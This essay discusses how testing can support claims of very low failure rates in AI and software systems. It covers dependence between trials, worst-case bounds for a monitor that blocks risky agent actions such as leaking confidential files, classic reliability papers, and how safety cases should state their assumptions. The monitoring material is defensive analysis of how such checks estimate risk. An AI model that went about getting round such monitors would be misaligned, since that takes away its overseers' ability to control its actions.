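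In the Klotz model, if λ = 1, a system that passes its first test never fails afterwards. An assessor who took this literally could be nearly certain that p is above 1 in 10,000 and just as certain that the system will not fail next year. Low confidence that p is below 1 in 10,000 is therefore a practical warning only if the passes were linked by something specific to the tests, such as a bad judge, that won't prevent failures after release. Salako and Zhao recommend studying the chance of failure-free operation separately, since doubts about independence may affect it differently.

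Doubts about negative dependence make no visible difference, because a system whose outcomes tend to alternate would rarely produce a long run of passes.

A few failures can help support a claim in the long run. If λ were 1, a record couldn't contain both passes and failures, so one failure among many passes rules out this most pessimistic explanation. In Salako and Zhao's driverless-car example, the claim is that fatal events occur less than once in 100 million miles, about the rate for human drivers. Doubts about independence eventually undermine the claim if there are no failures, whereas confidence can approach certainty if there are a few. Each extra failure greatly increases the miles required, and consecutive failures increase them further. But if the failures are isolated and the assessor's belief in positive dependence is at least as strong as their belief that the car meets its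 design goal, confidence stays at zero however far the cars drive.

### When assuming independence does little harm

Mild dependence has little effect. With λ = 0.1, a record with no failures loses about a tenth of its value as evidence, which is trivial compared with the other uncertainties in most AI tests. Salako and Zhao cite a 1996 study by Chen and Mills that reached a similar conclusion with conventional statistics.

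Assuming independence can also be reasonable on physical grounds. For example, a reactor protection system may act only rarely and reset its state between demands. Separate chatbot sessions with no shared memory are fairly similar, if the tester draws a new prompt at random for each.

The possibility of dependence may not matter early in testing. Salako and Zhao compared assessors who assumed independence with assessors who gave a 5% probability to each kind of dependence. The two groups' confidence in the system was almost the same at first and diverged as failure-free tests accumulated. It stayed close for longer when the assessors began with more confidence.

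The independence assumption also matters more when the developer wants to claim higher confidence. With a 70% belief that the system is fault-free, 95% confidence requires the probability of positive dependence to be below about 3.7%. For 99% confidence, it must be below about 0.7%, which few people could defend for a test scored by a language model.

Even a small doubt about independence can sharply raise the bound. In one example from Salako and Zhao, a system that can't be fault-free passes 100,000 tests. Assuming independence, the assessor can be 99% confident that p is below 0.000047. If the assessor assigns just a 0.35% probability to positive dependence, the 99% limit rises to 0.1, about 2,000 times higher. A 99% confidence claim allows only 1% doubt in total, and passing tests can't reduce the doubt about independence.

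### Worst cases over every joint distribution

The Klotz model allows only one pattern of dependence, in which each trial depends on the one before. A more cautious analyst can allow every pattern consistent with the individual failure probabilities. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) does this for a monitor that checks each action an agent proposes and blocks it if the risk is too high.

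In their example, an agent runs a redaction tool on file A to remove confidential information, merges the result with file B, and sends the merged file to an outside company. File A has a 90% chance of containing confidential information, file B has a 20% chance, and the tool fails 10% of the time. If these are independent, the chance of a leak is

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 − (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2) = 27.2%

In the worst case, the tool fails only when file A is confidential, which contributes 10%, and file B is confidential only on other occasions, which adds 20%. The chance of a leak is then 30%. By the same reasoning, the chance in the best case is 20%. A monitor that blocks anything with a risk of 30% or more would block the email if it used the worst case but allow it if it assumed independence.

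The difference is small here, but it can be much larger. If the agent redacts the same file twice and each attempt has a 10% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1% if the attempts are independent, but 10% if the second attempt always misses the same name as the first.

The exact worst case is slow to compute because the number of combinations doubles with every new uncertain fact. The team's faster method tracks only single facts and pairs of facts. They prove that its answer is never below the true worst case. On two sets of agent tasks, the method took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average.

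They compared it with Monte Carlo estimates, which come from simulating the agent's actions 10,000 times with independent failures and counting the leaks. The table shows the share of risky actions each method blocked on command-line tasks, in two versions of the comparison.

| Risk at which the monitor blocks | Monte Carlo, first version | Monte Carlo, second version | Worst-case method, both versions |
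|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 96% | 100% |
| 50% | 70% | 83% | 100% |
| 80% | 64% | 94% | 100% |

An action counted as risky if its exact worst-case probability was above the threshold, so a method designed to find the worst case was bound to do well. The probabilities for the files and tools were random numbers, and nobody observed actual leaks. The experiment is good evidence that the fast method is accurate, but it doesn't show how often assuming independence would lead to a leak in practice.

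The two Monte Carlo columns also differ for a reason unrelated to independence. Each input probability had a range, from which the first version picked a random value and the second took the highest. Much of the first version's poor performance therefore seems to come from using middling values, although the random inputs may also have differed between the versions.

Assuming independence can also overstate risk when confidential files tend to occur together. When the team specified that all the input files were positively correlated and set the threshold at 20%, only 61% of the actions that Monte Carlo blocked were risky by the worst-case standard, compared with 98% for the team's own method.

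### How much testing very low failure rates need

Two papers from 1993 are still the standard warnings against claiming extremely low failure rates. Both mostly assume that failures occur independently at a constant rate, so positive dependence would make their conclusions more pessimistic.

Butler and Finelli calculate the testing time for a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for about 1.1 million years on average before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running together would take 114 years. Testing takes much less time for a system that acts rarely but is quick to test. If it handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected time is 16 days.

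Language models are closer to the exception, because a run takes seconds and a company can do thousands at once. At the price Broadwater reported for small models, the 58 million clean tests needed to support a million uses would cost about $4,900. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap computing had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. The main doubt is then whether the test software and the oracle are trustworthy, which running more tests doesn't resolve.

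Their original paper, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, gives a simple formula for an assessor who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate. After t hours without a failure, the chance of another s hours without one is

t/(t + s)

A system that has run without failure for some period has a 50% chance of running for as long again. Similarly, a system with 3,000 failure-free trials has about a 0.3% chance of getting through the next million without a failure. To justify much more confidence than this, the assessor has to start with strong beliefs about the system's reliability. Someone who can test for only 1,000 hours and wants to claim a typical life of a million hours must more or less believe the claim before testing.

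Littlewood and Strigini find that adding a company's record of successful products to a long test without failures improves confidence, but not dramatically. If the company's development method has produced n successful products out of n, and the assessor knew nothing about the method beforehand, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successes out of eight, that chance is 90%.

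How much redundancy reduces risk depends heavily on whether failures are independent. Butler and Finelli consider three versions of a program that vote once a second, each failing on one input in a million. If they fail independently, the chance that at least two fail on the same input during an hour is about 1 in 100 million. Without independence, it could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100. The upper figure can be halved, because the vote fails only when at least two versions fail, but it is still more than 100,000 times the independent estimate.

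At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, for example, the software-based protection system had a target of one failure in 1,000 demands, and its hardwired backup had a target of 1 in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini give the requirement for the whole protection system as 1 in 10 million, which is the product of the two targets. Assuming the whole system fails only if both parts do, meeting both targets guarantees a failure probability of 1 in 10 million when failures are independent, but only 1 in 10,000 in the worst case.

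Littlewood and Strigini deny that their 1993 paper set a general limit on how low a risk anyone can claim, although engineers sometimes cite it as proof that nobody can support a claim below about 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. They say the limit depends on the system and the evidence, and that claiming the same limit for every system would be absurd.

### Are the bounds too loose to use?

Worst-case bounds can be too loose. Suppose an agent merges 100 files, each with a 1% chance of being confidential. The worst case is a 100% chance that the result is confidential, though the true figure could be as low as 1%. A monitor that used the worst case would block nearly everything an agent did late in a long task. Solko-Breslin and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can reach 100% on long tasks even when every starting probability is tiny. The thesis *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based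 Systems* also concedes that some conservative results are too conservative and proposes ways of dealing with this, but it defends others as warnings to engineers and regulators.

A developer can tighten a bound by adding assumptions they can justify. Solko-Breslin and colleagues let the user specify that certain failures are independent, or positively or negatively correlated, without assuming anything about the rest. This seems better than choosing between full independence and no assumptions, because anyone who disagrees can see which assumption to challenge.

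A loose bound can also help a developer decide what to do next. In the reactor example, going from 100,000 clean tests to a million does not raise confidence above 87.5%, but reducing the probability of positive dependence from 10% to 1% raises the maximum confidence to 98.6%. The developer should therefore check the existing tests instead of running more, for instance by planting known failures to see if the judge catches them, or by comparing the test inputs with real ones. Someone who assumed independence would have no reason to do this, since their confidence would already be above 99.9%.

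The bounds are much less useful for choosing between two systems, because both may have a worst case near 100%. They are also unhelpful if any doubt leads to a system being rejected. A hospital that rejected every tool with a worst-case risk above 1% might keep using something worse. A sensible developer would calculate the risk both with and without assuming independence. If both results lead to the same decision, the developer needn't worry about dependence. If they don't, the developer knows that the decision depends on an assumption they haven't tested.

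Littlewood and Strigini call it "a benefit, not a defect" that probabilistic arguments sometimes reveal how little confidence we can have before release. They are right as long as someone is free to act on that finding by delaying the release or accepting a weaker claim.

### Stating the assumptions in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If it relies on a failure rate, it may assume independence between the trials in a test, between layers of safeguards, or between the errors of a judge and those of the model it scores. A reader can't check the argument without knowing which of these assumptions it makes.

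Older industries have not always managed this. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, recommends probabilistic testing but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini were harsher about DO-178B, a standard for aircraft software. In their paraphrase, it requires a very low failure probability, accepts that nobody can prove the software achieves it, and certifies the software by some other, insufficient method. They admit that some people called this paraphrase a caricature.

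Solko-Breslin and colleagues' paper is a useful example from an AI developer, though it is research and not a safety case. They assume nothing about how the failures of different tools are related, and they explicitly state that attackers must not be able to influence the tools' failure rates. But they calculate those rates from a Clopper–Pearson limit on what they call "independent evaluation trials", so the method still assumes independence in its inputs, though not between the agent's actions.

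Suppose a redaction tool makes no mistakes on 1,000 test documents. If the documents are independent, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 0.3%, and the worst-case chance of a leak in the earlier example is 20.3%. If they instead came from 50 templates, and the tool handles every document from a template in the same way, the limit rises to 5.8% and the worst case to 25.8%. Calculations about the agent's later steps cannot correct for wrongly treating the documents as independent.

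Researchers at AI companies sometimes state such assumptions clearly, as the mostly Anthropic team that forecast rare behaviours did. But warnings in research papers are weak evidence about how carefully companies argue for releasing a particular model.

Stating the doubt as a number would help. A developer could write that 100,000 tests found no failures, and that there is a 10% chance that the prompts or the judge would have hidden any failures. A regulator who thinks 30% is more realistic could then redo the calculation. Starting from the 70% belief in a fault-free system used in the reactor example, the ceiling on confidence would fall from 87.5% to 70%, so the 100,000 tests would not have raised confidence at all.
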